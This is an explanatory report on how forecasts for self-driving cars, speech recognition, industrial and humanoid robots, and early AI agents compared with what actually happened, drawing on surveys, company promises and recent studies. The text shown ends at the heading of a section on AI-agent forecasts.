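Companies usually gave much earlier dates for self-driving cars than outside experts did. Bloomberg New Energy Finance, a research firm, summed up the carmakers' public statements in early 2018 as putting level 4 vehicles in commercial use around 2020 and level 5 about five years later, according to Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away*. The table lists some of the best-known promises.

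| Who and when | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York | About 2018 | Still impossible |
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 taxis without steering wheels, in high volume | 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing the system, closed in 2022 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
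| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Its company Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022; General Motors stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | A little over 70,000 trips a day in late 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla taxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla's first taxi service opened in June 2025 |
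| Musk, July 2025 | A taxi service for about half of the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |

Waymo belongs on this list even though it succeeded. It now provides more than half a million rides a week, about a fourteenth of what it had planned for around 2022. In November 2017 it announced that it would soon carry members of the public in Chandler, Arizona, at first with an employee in the back seat. It took three more years to open a driverless service to the general public.

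Ford, General Motors and Waymo all promised narrow deployments, and all three missed their own dates. Waymo's taxi was still early compared with Underwood's preface or Brooks's 2032 forecast for San Francisco. Whether a narrow deployment beat the forecasts therefore depends on which forecasts one collects, and company announcements alone would show both narrow and general deployment slipping.

Musk's deadlines got shorter over time, and what he promised got smaller. In 2016 he gave himself about two years to deliver a car that could cross the continent alone. In 2019 he gave himself less than two years, and in 2025 he gave himself about five months to offer a taxi service to half of the country. Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began to offer some rides without one in January 2026. The Cybercab taxis it launched that September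 are a narrow deployment, and they came about six years after Musk's date for a million taxis. Forecasters still have no reliable date for the general deployment he promised for 2018.

People in the industry were often more cautious in private polls than in announcements. At a Bloomberg summit in early 2018, about 300 executives estimated when American consumers would be able to buy a level 5 car. Nearly 75% said 2030 or later and 40% said after 2030, which puts the median at 2030. Annie Lien, an independent analyst on a panel there, thought most people would have said 2020 if asked two or four years earlier. Underwood's results cast doubt on this, since in 2014 his experts had also given a median of 2030.

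Many forecasters also expected driverless trucks to succeed early on long highway routes. Ryan Popple, who ran the electric-bus maker Proterra, said at the same summit that long-haul trucking would come first, perhaps within two or three years. Seven years later, in spring 2025, Aurora ran its first driverless freight between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

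### What the public expected

For *When will most cars drive fully automatically?* (2019), Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and De Winter ran 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019. They asked 18,970 members of the public in 128 countries when most cars in their own country would be able to drive fully automatically. The median answer was 2030.

The question was when most cars would be fully automatic, while Underwood and the Bloomberg poll had asked about first introduction or first sale. The public's answer was 2030, the year in which the experts expected to see the first fully automatic cars. That date is now almost certainly wrong. Cars commonly stay on the road for more than a decade, so manufacturers would have had to be selling self-driving cars in large numbers years ago. A comparison group at a technical university gave a median of 2040, which is still possible but would need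 general deployment to begin soon.

Respondents became more cautious. Between 15% and 22% of those who answered from 2014 to 2016 expected most cars to be automatic by 2020, compared with 3% to 5% in 2018. Part of that fall was inevitable, because by 2018 it was clear that most cars would not be automatic within two years. Among people who took several of the surveys, 39.4% moved their predicted date later and 35.3% moved it earlier, a slight drift toward later dates. With so many people moving in each direction, much of the change was probably guesswork.

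People who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot gave significantly earlier dates than those who had not, and so did people in richer countries. Hearing about a system that works on some roads seems to have led people to expect sooner a system that works on all roads. The survey can't prove this, since people who already expected driverless cars soon may have followed the news more closely.

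## The forecast record for speech recognition

In 1997, the speech scientist Roger Moore surveyed attendees of the IEEE workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding, which draws the field's leading researchers. He gave them twelve statements, such as "Voice recognition is commonly available at home", and asked them to write the year in which each would become true, or an X for never. He repeated the survey every six years, later with Ricard Marxer, for a total of five surveys. The table gives the combined answers to the twelve original statements, as reported in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023).

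| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median date | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Answers of "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

The median forecast among surveyed ASRU attendees was 2010 in the 1997 survey and 2020 in the 2003 survey. That jump overstates the change, because people favor round years. Moore and Marxer looked at the whole spread of answers and put the average shift at six years, the same as the time between the surveys, so the events had come no nearer. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that the most common answers in both years were about ten years ahead. One person in 1997 answered "in 10 years" to every question, adding that this had been valid for 25 years and would stay valid for another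 25.

The forecasts mostly stopped slipping after 2009. Over the next twelve years the median forecast date moved only two years later, and by 2021 the average event was forecast to be nine years away instead of 19. But only 21 people answered in 2021, so each respondent accounts for about 5% of the answers to any statement.

The researchers were more pessimistic in private than in public. They found the 1997 results so negative that they agreed not to publish them, because they feared the effect on funding agencies. The figures came out only in 2005.

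### Phone menus, plane tickets and open conversation

Four of the statements show how differently the dates moved.

| Statement, shortened | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most automated telephone menus accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Booking a flight by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Speech recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
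| A person can chat by phone with a machine for over ten minutes without realizing it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

In 1997 and 2003, survey respondents thought speech recognition in telephone menus was five years away, and in 2009 they thought it was six years away. The forecast for voice booking lengthened from ten years to 17 by 2015, when 41% of respondents thought it would never become the norm. The forecast for open conversation moved 20 years nearer.

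This doesn't fit well with the claim that narrow deployments come early and general ones slip, since booking a flight is a narrow task with a small vocabulary, while a ten-minute chat can cover any topic. Part of the explanation is that the menu and booking statements are about how common a use is, while the chat statement only requires that a use be possible. Flight information by voice was possible long before 1997. The AT&T Archives (2013) describe a 1989 film of a system that answered airline questions over the telephone almost in real time, with a vocabulary of 132 words. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, a 1997 review from AT&T's laboratories, Rabiner judged the technology more than suitable for this kind of task.

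Customers turned to the web instead. In an earlier paper with the same main title, on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer reported that respondents had come to see booking online as easier. Callers also disliked speech menus. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Moore's timeline of the field, lists a 2009 survey in which 40% of people avoided speech systems whenever possible. In another survey, from 2012, only 18% of the call centers that greeted callers with an automated menu used speech recognition in it. The median respondent in 1997 had expected most menus to accept speech by 2002. As with driverless shuttles and truck platoons, a forecaster who looked only at technical difficulty would have predicted these narrow uses far too early.

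The date in the chat row, by contrast, stayed at 2050 for three surveys. Respondents probably meant "far off" rather than that particular year, and about a third of them said never each time. By 2015 only 5% said never. Moore and Marxer suggest that researchers became more confident because of Apple's launch of its Siri assistant in 2011 and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

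The researchers did not expect their own methods to change so much. In 2003, most recognizers relied on hidden Markov models, a statistical way of matching sounds to words, and 41% of respondents thought the field would never completely abandon them. In 2021 nobody thought so, and the median predicted date for abandoning them was 2025. Long experience did not help much either, as Moore found in 2009 that people's years in the field did not correlate with their optimism.

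### Systems that needed only a few words

The surveys cannot show whether the first narrow speech systems beat expectations, because several were already serving callers by 1997. The best known was AT&T's. In March 1992 the company announced it would automate many of the long-distance calls that operators handled (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A caller dialed 0 and the number, then said "collect", and the person called said "yes" to accept the charges. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* called the system the biggest and most visible use of speech recognition up to then.

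AT&T had chosen a task with five kinds of call to tell apart: collect, calling card, person-to-person, billed to a third number, and operator. A caller could reach a human operator at any time by saying "operator", and one also came on the line if the caller seemed to be struggling. An operator would have taken the call before automation, so a failure only delayed the caller by a few seconds, while each successful call saved AT&T an operator's time.

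Other telephone companies chose even narrower tasks. Nortel's billing system had to distinguish only "yes" from "no". In early 1990, New England Telephone installed a system that asked callers whose calls had gone astray which number they had dialed. It used speech recognition only for people who did not key in the number. *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reports that the system at first relieved operators of more than 20,000 calls a day. Within about three years, the company had nearly finished replacing the old switches that made the question necessary.

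Rabiner's rule for such systems was to match the task to the technology and to build in ways of correcting failures. He gave credit card numbers as an example of a task that looks easy and isn't. Suppose a recognizer gets 0.5% of digits wrong. The chance of at least one error in a 16-digit number is then

1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 7.7%,

and it rises to about 15% if the error rate per digit doubles. Rabiner thought that selling such a service before the rate fell below 0.5% was a formula for failure. "Collect" has no such problem, because the system needs to get only one word right.

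Medical dictation succeeded for partly similar reasons. Rabiner listed stylized medical and legal reports among the applications that already worked in 1997. A radiologist uses the same phrases all day, can train the software on a single voice, and can read the report before signing it. Training was very important at the time, and Dragon's NaturallySpeaking, the first dictation program on general sale that didn't require pauses between words, needed 18 minutes of a user's speech before it could start. In 2007 a computer magazine put speech recognition on a list of the 20 worst technologies of all time, but conceded that it had found a niche in medicine.

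Authors missed some errors when they checked their own reports. Moore's timeline includes a 2011 study in which breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition were eight times as likely to contain major errors as reports typed by people from dictation. The same year, hospitals in Leeds, England, planned to cut about 90 of their 370 full-time medical secretaries as they brought in a speech recognition system. By 2013, patient complaints had put the project in serious trouble.

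### The dates that Kurzweil and Gates gave

The boldest dates for speech came from people who sold computing products. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose company had made dictation software, published several in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Moore added some of Kurzweil's predictions to his 2003 survey and asked respondents to give their own dates rather than to agree or disagree with Kurzweil.

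| Kurzweil's forecast | Kurzweil's date | Survey median, 2003 | Survey median, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speaking | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Most routine business is between a person and a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Translating telephones connect people with no common language | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |

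Kurzweil was wrong on all four dates, and the researchers' forecast for translating telephones may have been too late. Microsoft released a service that translated Skype calls to the public in December 2014, five years after Kurzweil's decade ended and 15 years before the median date researchers gave in 2003. Yet a year later the survey median was 2035, so respondents must have had something better in mind than the service already available. The statement sets no standard of quality, so a forecaster could defend either 2014 or a date still to come.

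Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, kept giving dates for speech recognition for a decade. Schreiber's *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition* quotes him as saying on October 1, 1997, that he expected speech to work well enough within ten years to be a standard part of how people use computers. Microsoft did include speech recognition in Windows Vista in January 2007, just inside the deadline. But at a demonstration for financial analysts six months earlier, the software had turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all."

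In March 2004 Gates said that speech would be in every device within ten years. In February 2008 he said that within five years people would do more internet searches by speaking than by typing. In 2015, two years after that deadline, the speech researchers' median date for speech replacing typed search was 2061, and 44% of them said never. (Replacing typed search is a harder condition than overtaking it.)

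Accuracy was no longer the main obstacle by then. A Stanford study in 2016 found that speech recognition on a phone was faster than typing, but a survey the same year found that only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public. People can have a good recognizer on their phones and still prefer to type when others are around. Forecasts of how widely people will use speech recognition have to allow for this preference, and neither man's forecast did.

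### Accuracy in 2026

Researchers measure speech recognizers by word error rate, which is the number of words the machine got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a transcript made by a person. If a speaker says "I was at home", the word error rate is 25% whether the machine writes "I was not at home" or "I was home".

In 2005 the best systems had word error rates of 20% to 30% (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*). The best current system averages about 4.4% on a public leaderboard, with about 2% on speech read aloud and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems as of March 2026, and the best average error rate was higher on longer recordings (7.32%) than on clips of up to 30 seconds (5.42%).

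The human-transcriber statement is now true in some conditions and false in others. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people listened to sentences mixed with loud background noise, which they could pause and replay. The listeners got 85.6% of the words right, while two modern recognizers got 95.0% and 94.1%. Without the noise, the recognizers still beat the listeners by two or three percentage points. Professional transcribers might have done better than these participants, but a recognizer that handles noise better than ordinary listeners is still a large change from the systems Rabiner described, which often mistook background noises for words.

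People still outperform machines on other material. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) measured word error rates against a human transcript of American radio. The machine's rate was 5.14%, and a second human transcriber's was 2.57% on a subset of the clips. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people identified license plate numbers in damaged emergency-radio audio better than Google's recognizer did. A system based on OpenAI's Whisper beat people only when the gaps in the signal were short.

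Speech recognition systems also fail in ways that people do not. In the noise study, Whisper models sometimes repeated the same words over and over, and in the worst case they made more than 20 errors for every word spoken.

### Accents and overlapping voices

Harrington and colleagues ran a recognizer on existing recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, English cities with strong local accents. Each man had spoken in a quiet room with a microphone at the neck. The recognizer got about 10% of the transcript wrong, compared with an average of 6.67% on the leaderboard's short clips, and most of the wrong words changed the meaning. The researchers could not make out 69 passages, but the recognizer produced text for 57 of them. AT&T's operator system passed struggling callers to a person, but nobody has a reason to step in when a transcript is full of guesses that look certain.

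Larger and newer systems have not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent each time maximizes the gaps, and the systems came from teams with different aims. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated from the leaderboard average would miss most of this, because only 12 of the 61 tests the developers had published gave any weight to accents.

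The gap seems fixable where someone has a reason to fix it. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of voice assistants for banking, closed much of the gap for one small recognizer by training it further on suitable recordings. The study also found that the total number of errors was a poor guide to usefulness, because getting an amount or a merchant's name wrong does more damage than several errors in minor words.

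Overlapping speech is harder to recognize. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested commercial recognizers on 129 real office meetings, each recorded with a single device in the room. About 30% of the speech overlapped. Error rates were about 30% to 39%, and higher with added noise. The researchers work for a company with a competing system, but the meetings come from a public test set.

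How much overlapping speech matters depends on the conversation. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) found overlap in about 3% of its meeting audio. The recognizer dropped close to 40% of the overlapped words, which would be one or two words in every hundred overall. A company could sell that recognizer for orderly meetings years before anyone had one that worked at a dinner party, where people often talk over each other.

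### Voice assistants

Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, went on general sale in the United States in June 2015. By 2021 the survey respondents regarded speech recognition at home as a reality, about 15 years later than the 1997 group had forecast.

Current assistants hold open conversations, and many work directly from sound to sound. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such assistants use a caller's tone as well as the words. In one task, the caller agrees to something while sounding frightened or reluctant, and a good assistant should check before going ahead. Some assistants responded largely as if they had only read a transcript. The speech recognizers in the same study made 1.5 to 2 times as many errors with second-language accents, and background chatter reduced their accuracy far more than music did.

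None of this rules out a ten-minute phone call in which the caller never suspects a machine. The statement requires only that such a call be possible, so one unsuspecting caller would be enough. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that made telephone bookings in such a natural voice that critics accused the company of deceiving the people who answered. A ten-minute call of this kind has probably happened by now. If so, the median forecasts made in 1997, 2003 and 2009 for this statement, the most open-ended of the four, were all more than 20 years too late.

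That would still not be general deployment. An assistant that can pass for a person in conversation may mishear a Bradford accent, lose track when two people speak at once, or take a frightened "yes" at face value. A business that wanted to replace everyone who answers its phones would have to handle all these callers, whereas AT&T in 1992 could send them to an operator.

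## The forecast record for robots

AT&T made speech recognition practical by limiting the task to a few words. Factories simplify a robot's job in much the same way. They deliver identical parts to the same spot, facing the same way, and fence off the machine to keep people out, so the robot has only one motion to repeat.

The first industrial robot, made by Unimation, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. The robot ran for 100,000 hours before it went to the Smithsonian Institution, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991).

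Early robots could neither see nor feel. Hunt and Hunt's *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983) explained that a robot could not tell whether it was holding the right part. If a part was the wrong size, or arrived in the wrong place or position, the robot failed. Engineers connected the robot to switches on the surrounding equipment to prevent accidents, and somebody had to check its work.

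Spot welding, which joins sheets of metal at a series of points, suited such a machine because car plants built only a few body shapes and the assembly line could position each body precisely. The work was also dull and dangerous for people. General Motors installed rows of welding robots at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, around 1970, and carmakers became the main buyers. Robot makers sold their machines as reprogrammable, but Hunt and Hunt found that owners rarely switched one to a new task.

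### What forecasters expected by 1990

Hunt and Hunt estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982. They collected other people's forecasts for 1990 and added their own.

| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 | US sales in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | – |
| Robot Institute of America, a trade association | 75,000–100,000 | – |
| Paul Aron, securities analyst | 94,000–95,000 | 21,575 |
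| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 31,350 |
| University of Michigan Delphi panel | 150,000 | 33,333 |
| Joseph Engelberger, founder of Unimation | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| **Actual** | **37,000 (in 1991)** | **about 3,000** |

Associated Press published the count of 37,000 in September 1991, and the sales figure comes from *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications*, an article by A3, the industry's current trade association. The Michigan panel used the same Delphi method as Underwood's later panel on cars. It had between 36 and 60 participants, up to 90% of them from companies that used robots. Hunt and Hunt calculated the panel's unit sales from its dollar figures.

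Every forecast was too high. Even the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range was about a third above the actual number, and the Michigan panel's forecasts were four times too high for the total and 11 times too high for annual sales.

Hunt and Hunt were the cautious ones. They were answering popular writers who expected 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, or ten for every robot in even the most optimistic industry forecasts. They also had a better guide than the one they used. They had looked up how fast two earlier technologies spread through American business. The number of computers grew by about 25% a year from 1961 to 1979, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, grew by about 15% a year from 1965 to 1981. Applying those rates to 7,000 robots for eight years gives

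7,000 × 1.25⁸ ≈ 42,000 and 7,000 × 1.15⁸ ≈ 21,000.

The actual number fell between the two. Hunt and Hunt treated these histories as background and relied on interviews, company plans and their own judgment, which implied growth of 30% to 40% a year.

For a few years they seemed to be right, or even too cautious. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, counted 6,250 American robots in 1982 and 20,000 in 1985, an increase of about 47% a year. Tani found that the number of robots per factory worker was growing at that same rate across six industrial countries, and thought the trend would help to predict future numbers. Five more years of it would have given the United States

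20,000 × 1.47⁵ ≈ 137,000

robots in 1990. Instead, growth dropped to around 12% a year. Anyone who checked the 1983 forecasts in 1985 would have gained confidence in them just before they failed.

Carmakers had cut their orders, including $90 million of orders from GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in the United States. At General Motors' showcase plant in Hamtramck, Michigan, robots had smashed cars, damaged one another and sprayed paint in the wrong places. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* blamed early American robots that were too complicated and buyers who expected too much of them. It also noted that American manufacturers had plenty of cheap unskilled labor, while Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers.

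### Welding, painting and assembly

Hunt and Hunt forecast each use of robots separately, but a count of American robots by use in 1990 is hard to find. According to ROS-Industrial's *Bar Chart References*, 53% of the robots delivered in North America in 1993 were for welding, 25% for handling materials, 8.5% for coating and 13.5% for everything else, presumably including assembly. The figures in the last column below are rough estimates made by applying those shares to the 37,000 robots of 1991.

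| Use | Hunt and Hunt's range for 1990 | Estimate for 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Welding | 8,700–14,100 | 19,700 |
| Painting and coating | 5,000–8,000 | 3,200 |
| Assembly | 9,200–23,800 | under 5,000 |
| Loading and unloading machines | 22,500–42,000 | under 9,200 |

Welding probably matched or beat the forecast, and every other application fell short. The assembly estimate is the least certain. By Tani's figures, about 55% of the robots that Japan exported in 1984 and 1985 were for assembly, and many of Japan's robot exports went to the United States, so the true number may be closer to the bottom of the range.

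Hunt and Hunt's forecast was accurate for the car industry, which had already arranged its work to suit robots, but it overestimated how fast other manufacturers would adopt them. Nearly half of American robots in the mid-1980s were in car plants and related factories. If that share still held in 1991, the car industry had about 18,500 robots, within the forecast range of 15,000 to 25,000. Other manufacturers also had about 18,500, but the forecast for them was 35,000 to 75,000.

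Loading a machine was a simple job that robots already did reliably, so difficulty does not explain the shortfall there, but the cost of making the job narrow may. The consultants William Tanner and William Adolfson put the cost of installing one robot to load a machine in a car plant at $125,000, of which the robot itself was $55,000. The rest covered conveyors, devices to turn parts the right way, guard rails, programming, lost output during start-up and other expenses. A plant that makes the same car all year can spread that cost over many parts, but a small workshop that makes 50 of something cannot.

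Hunt and Hunt warned that assembly was harder because a robot without a sense of touch couldn't detect whether a part had gone in properly. General Motors still planned to have 5,000 assembly robots by 1990, nearly twice as many as its welding robots. Japan was far ahead: about 40% of the robots its makers shipped between 1982 and 1985 were for assembly, compared with roughly 10% of those installed in several European countries. In Japan's electrical industry the share was over 80%. So robots could do some assembly, at least in factories that made large numbers of electrical products.

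Another forecast was for something closer to general deployment. Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University, who had surveyed 16 companies, thought robots could conceivably replace almost all machine operators in manufacturing by 2025. American factories still employ millions of production workers.

### From Foxconn to Amazon

In 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, said the company would go from 10,000 robots to a million within three years. At the time, the whole world had a little over a million factory robots. In late 2016, Foxconn had about 40,000. Electronics assembly was still difficult to automate because the parts are small and the models change often. The electrical and electronics industry is now the largest buyer of robots in China, installing 96,400 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*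 (2026). At that rate, that whole industry in China would need about ten years to install Gou's million.

Robots have still spread widely in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number at work in 2025 at 5 million, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. US factories installed nearly 38,500, according to Li's *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (2026). That is more robots than the whole country had in 1991, but slightly fewer than the 40,000 Engelberger had thought it might buy in 1990.

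Carmakers are still the largest American buyers of robots, with 13,500 of the 38,000 (about 36%) in the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The recovery in 2025 came from the food industry and other businesses outside manufacturing, so robots are moving into new kinds of work, but about 35 years later than Hunt and Hunt expected.

Amazon reached a million robots in mid-2025, 13 years after it bought the company that made its first ones. Most carry shelves or carts across warehouse floors to people who pick out the items. This job is narrower than assembling a phone because the robot doesn't have to handle the goods. Amazon's Vulcan robot, introduced in 2025, does handle them, using a sense of touch. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses and would ask a person to deal with the others.

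### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a head, arms and usually legs. Its makers hope it can work in places built for people, without added conveyors and fences, which would remove much of the cost of making a job narrow.

Humanoid robot shipments are growing very fast, but counts of them differ widely. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. For the same six months, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 worldwide from two research firms, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. Whether a forecast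 of 30,000 for that period was right would therefore depend on which count was used.

A shipped robot may not be doing any work. Liao described robots on trial factory lines. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), one of the main Chinese makers sells research robots to laboratories, another sells to carmakers, and a third runs robots in shops and pharmacies. In the best-known American trial, the company Figure had a humanoid load sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina for most of 2025. Loading more than 90,000 parts was an achievement, but the job was machine loading of the kind Hunt and Hunt had expected tens of thousands of ordinary robots to do by 1990.

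Tesla has missed its targets for its Optimus humanoid robot. In April 2024 Elon Musk said the company might start selling Optimus by the end of 2025, and in January 2025 he said it planned to build about 10,000 that year. Tesla sold none in 2025. In January 2026 Musk said Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's own factories.

### Brooks's dates for homes and hands

Rodney Brooks's 2018 forecasts covered four abilities that robots would need outside the factory. He gave a no-earlier-than date for each, and he also hoped for dexterous hands by 2040. The last column gives his own view in mid-2026.

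| Event | No earlier than | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |
| Moving around just about any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | 2026 | Not yet shown |
| The same, as an expensive product | 2030 | In danger |
| The same, as an affordable product | 2035 | In danger |
| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Right, called early |
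| Carrying a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door, in a laboratory demonstration | 2025 | Nothing plausible yet |
| The same, in real use | 2028 | Right, called early |

Brooks describes a no-earlier-than date as "in danger", although a delay can only make such a date more likely to hold. He evidently also treats these dates as estimates of when the products will arrive, and he now expects those estimates to prove too optimistic. He says he was also too optimistic about robots that help the elderly. In 2018 he assumed that governments would pay for the basic research as populations aged, but they did not. He knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of the tasks involved.

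He mainly argues that real homes are hard for robots. In demonstrations of humanoids, he says, the "homes" are movie sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He has some authority here, because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. A robot vacuum cleaner is a narrow system with one task, usually on one floor, and if it gets stuck it can stop and wait for its owner.

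Companies have used people to do what their robots cannot, as Waymo has. Brooks counts at least three people for every delivery by a food-delivery robot. One loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator can take over when there is trouble. Home humanoids also rely on people. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, Neo, promising American deliveries in 2026. Owners could book a remote worker to guide Neo through chores it could not do alone. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried one that October, a person controlled it during every chore.

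In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks uses an example from his own work to show how long such skills take to mature. In 1985, he and two researchers in Toulouse independently published the same idea for helping a robot map its surroundings. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves, but when it recognizes a place it has been before, it can correct that estimate and all the earlier ones. Making this practical with cameras took about 30 years of other people's work, and then cheap graphics chips.

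### The case against Brooks

Several companies and university laboratories are trying to train robots to work without the fixed conditions of a factory. A general robot model is a neural network that learns from recordings of many robots doing many tasks and turns camera images, usually with a written instruction, into movements. Its developers hope it will work in kitchens that were not in its training data, much as a language model can handle a new sentence.

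The best evidence for robots is from trials in unfamiliar homes. In early 2024, researchers at New York University tested a system called OK-Robot in ten homes. After a person scanned the room with a phone, the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and about 82% when the rooms were tidier. Later that year, another New York University project reported a 90% success rate over 2,950 attempts in 25 places new to the robot, though only on five simple tasks such as opening a drawer or picking up a napkin.

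In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence went further with a model called π0.5, trained partly on data from robots working in about 100 homes. The company had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the data. The model did better when its training included more homes, and with about 100 it came close to a model that had trained in the test home. If that trend continues, reaching "just about any US home" may be mostly a matter of collecting more data, and Brooks's 30-year example would be a poor guide, because the cheap chips already exist.

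These trials took place in real homes rather than on the movie sets that Brooks complains about, but they don't meet his condition of a robot that can get around just about any US home. The robots had wheels and could not climb the steps he included, and the developers chose the homes and the chores. Home robots also need dexterity, and Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has argued that robots cannot learn dexterity from video of people at work, since video does not record touch. Amazon gave its Vulcan robot a sense of touch, which suggests that its engineers see the same gap and can partly close it. "Pathetic" is too vague to score, though, and Brooks has a commercial interest, as the developers do, because his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

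The more actions a chore requires, the less likely a robot is to finish it without a mistake. If clearing a table takes ten actions and the robot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes without a mistake only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A robot that can notice and correct mistakes, such as dropping a fork, will succeed much more often, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

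## The forecast record for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. To fix a bug, it might read the files, change a few lines, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Like a robot clearing a table, it has to complete a long chain of actions, but more of its mistakes are reversible, because a developer can restore an earlier version of a file. A company can also copy an agent onto as many computers as it can pay for, without installing conveyors or fences.

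An agent's operating domain consists of the tasks it may take on and the data and tools it may use. A company that lets an agent read error logs and draft bug reports, but not change the code, has deployed it narrowly. General deployment would mean the company could give an agent any task it would give a competent remote worker. That excludes physical work, so it is an easier target than a robot that can do any chore.

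### 2025 as the year of agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Others in the industry called 2025 the year of agents. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the label on October 17, 2025, and the next day found a podcast in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said it would be more like a decade of agents.

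Willison (2025) noticed that he and Karpathy were defining "agent" differently. Willison calls a model that runs tools in a loop an agent, and coding agents of that kind were already good. Karpathy meant something that people could treat as an employee or an intern. He said agents fell short because they were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer well and did not remember what people told them. He also argued that each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. So in 2025 the forecast came true for narrow deployment and failed for general deployment, much as a similar forecast would have for cars.

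Even for coding, the forecast of 2025 was slightly early. A programmer with almost four decades' experience wrote in *November Inflection* (2026) that the important moment came in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The programmer stopped writing code by hand at about that time. Willison (2026) called 2026 the year this way of working really took off, at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else. A year's delay between first use and heavy use is short compared with the decades Brooks expects for software.

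### What 421 forecasters expected

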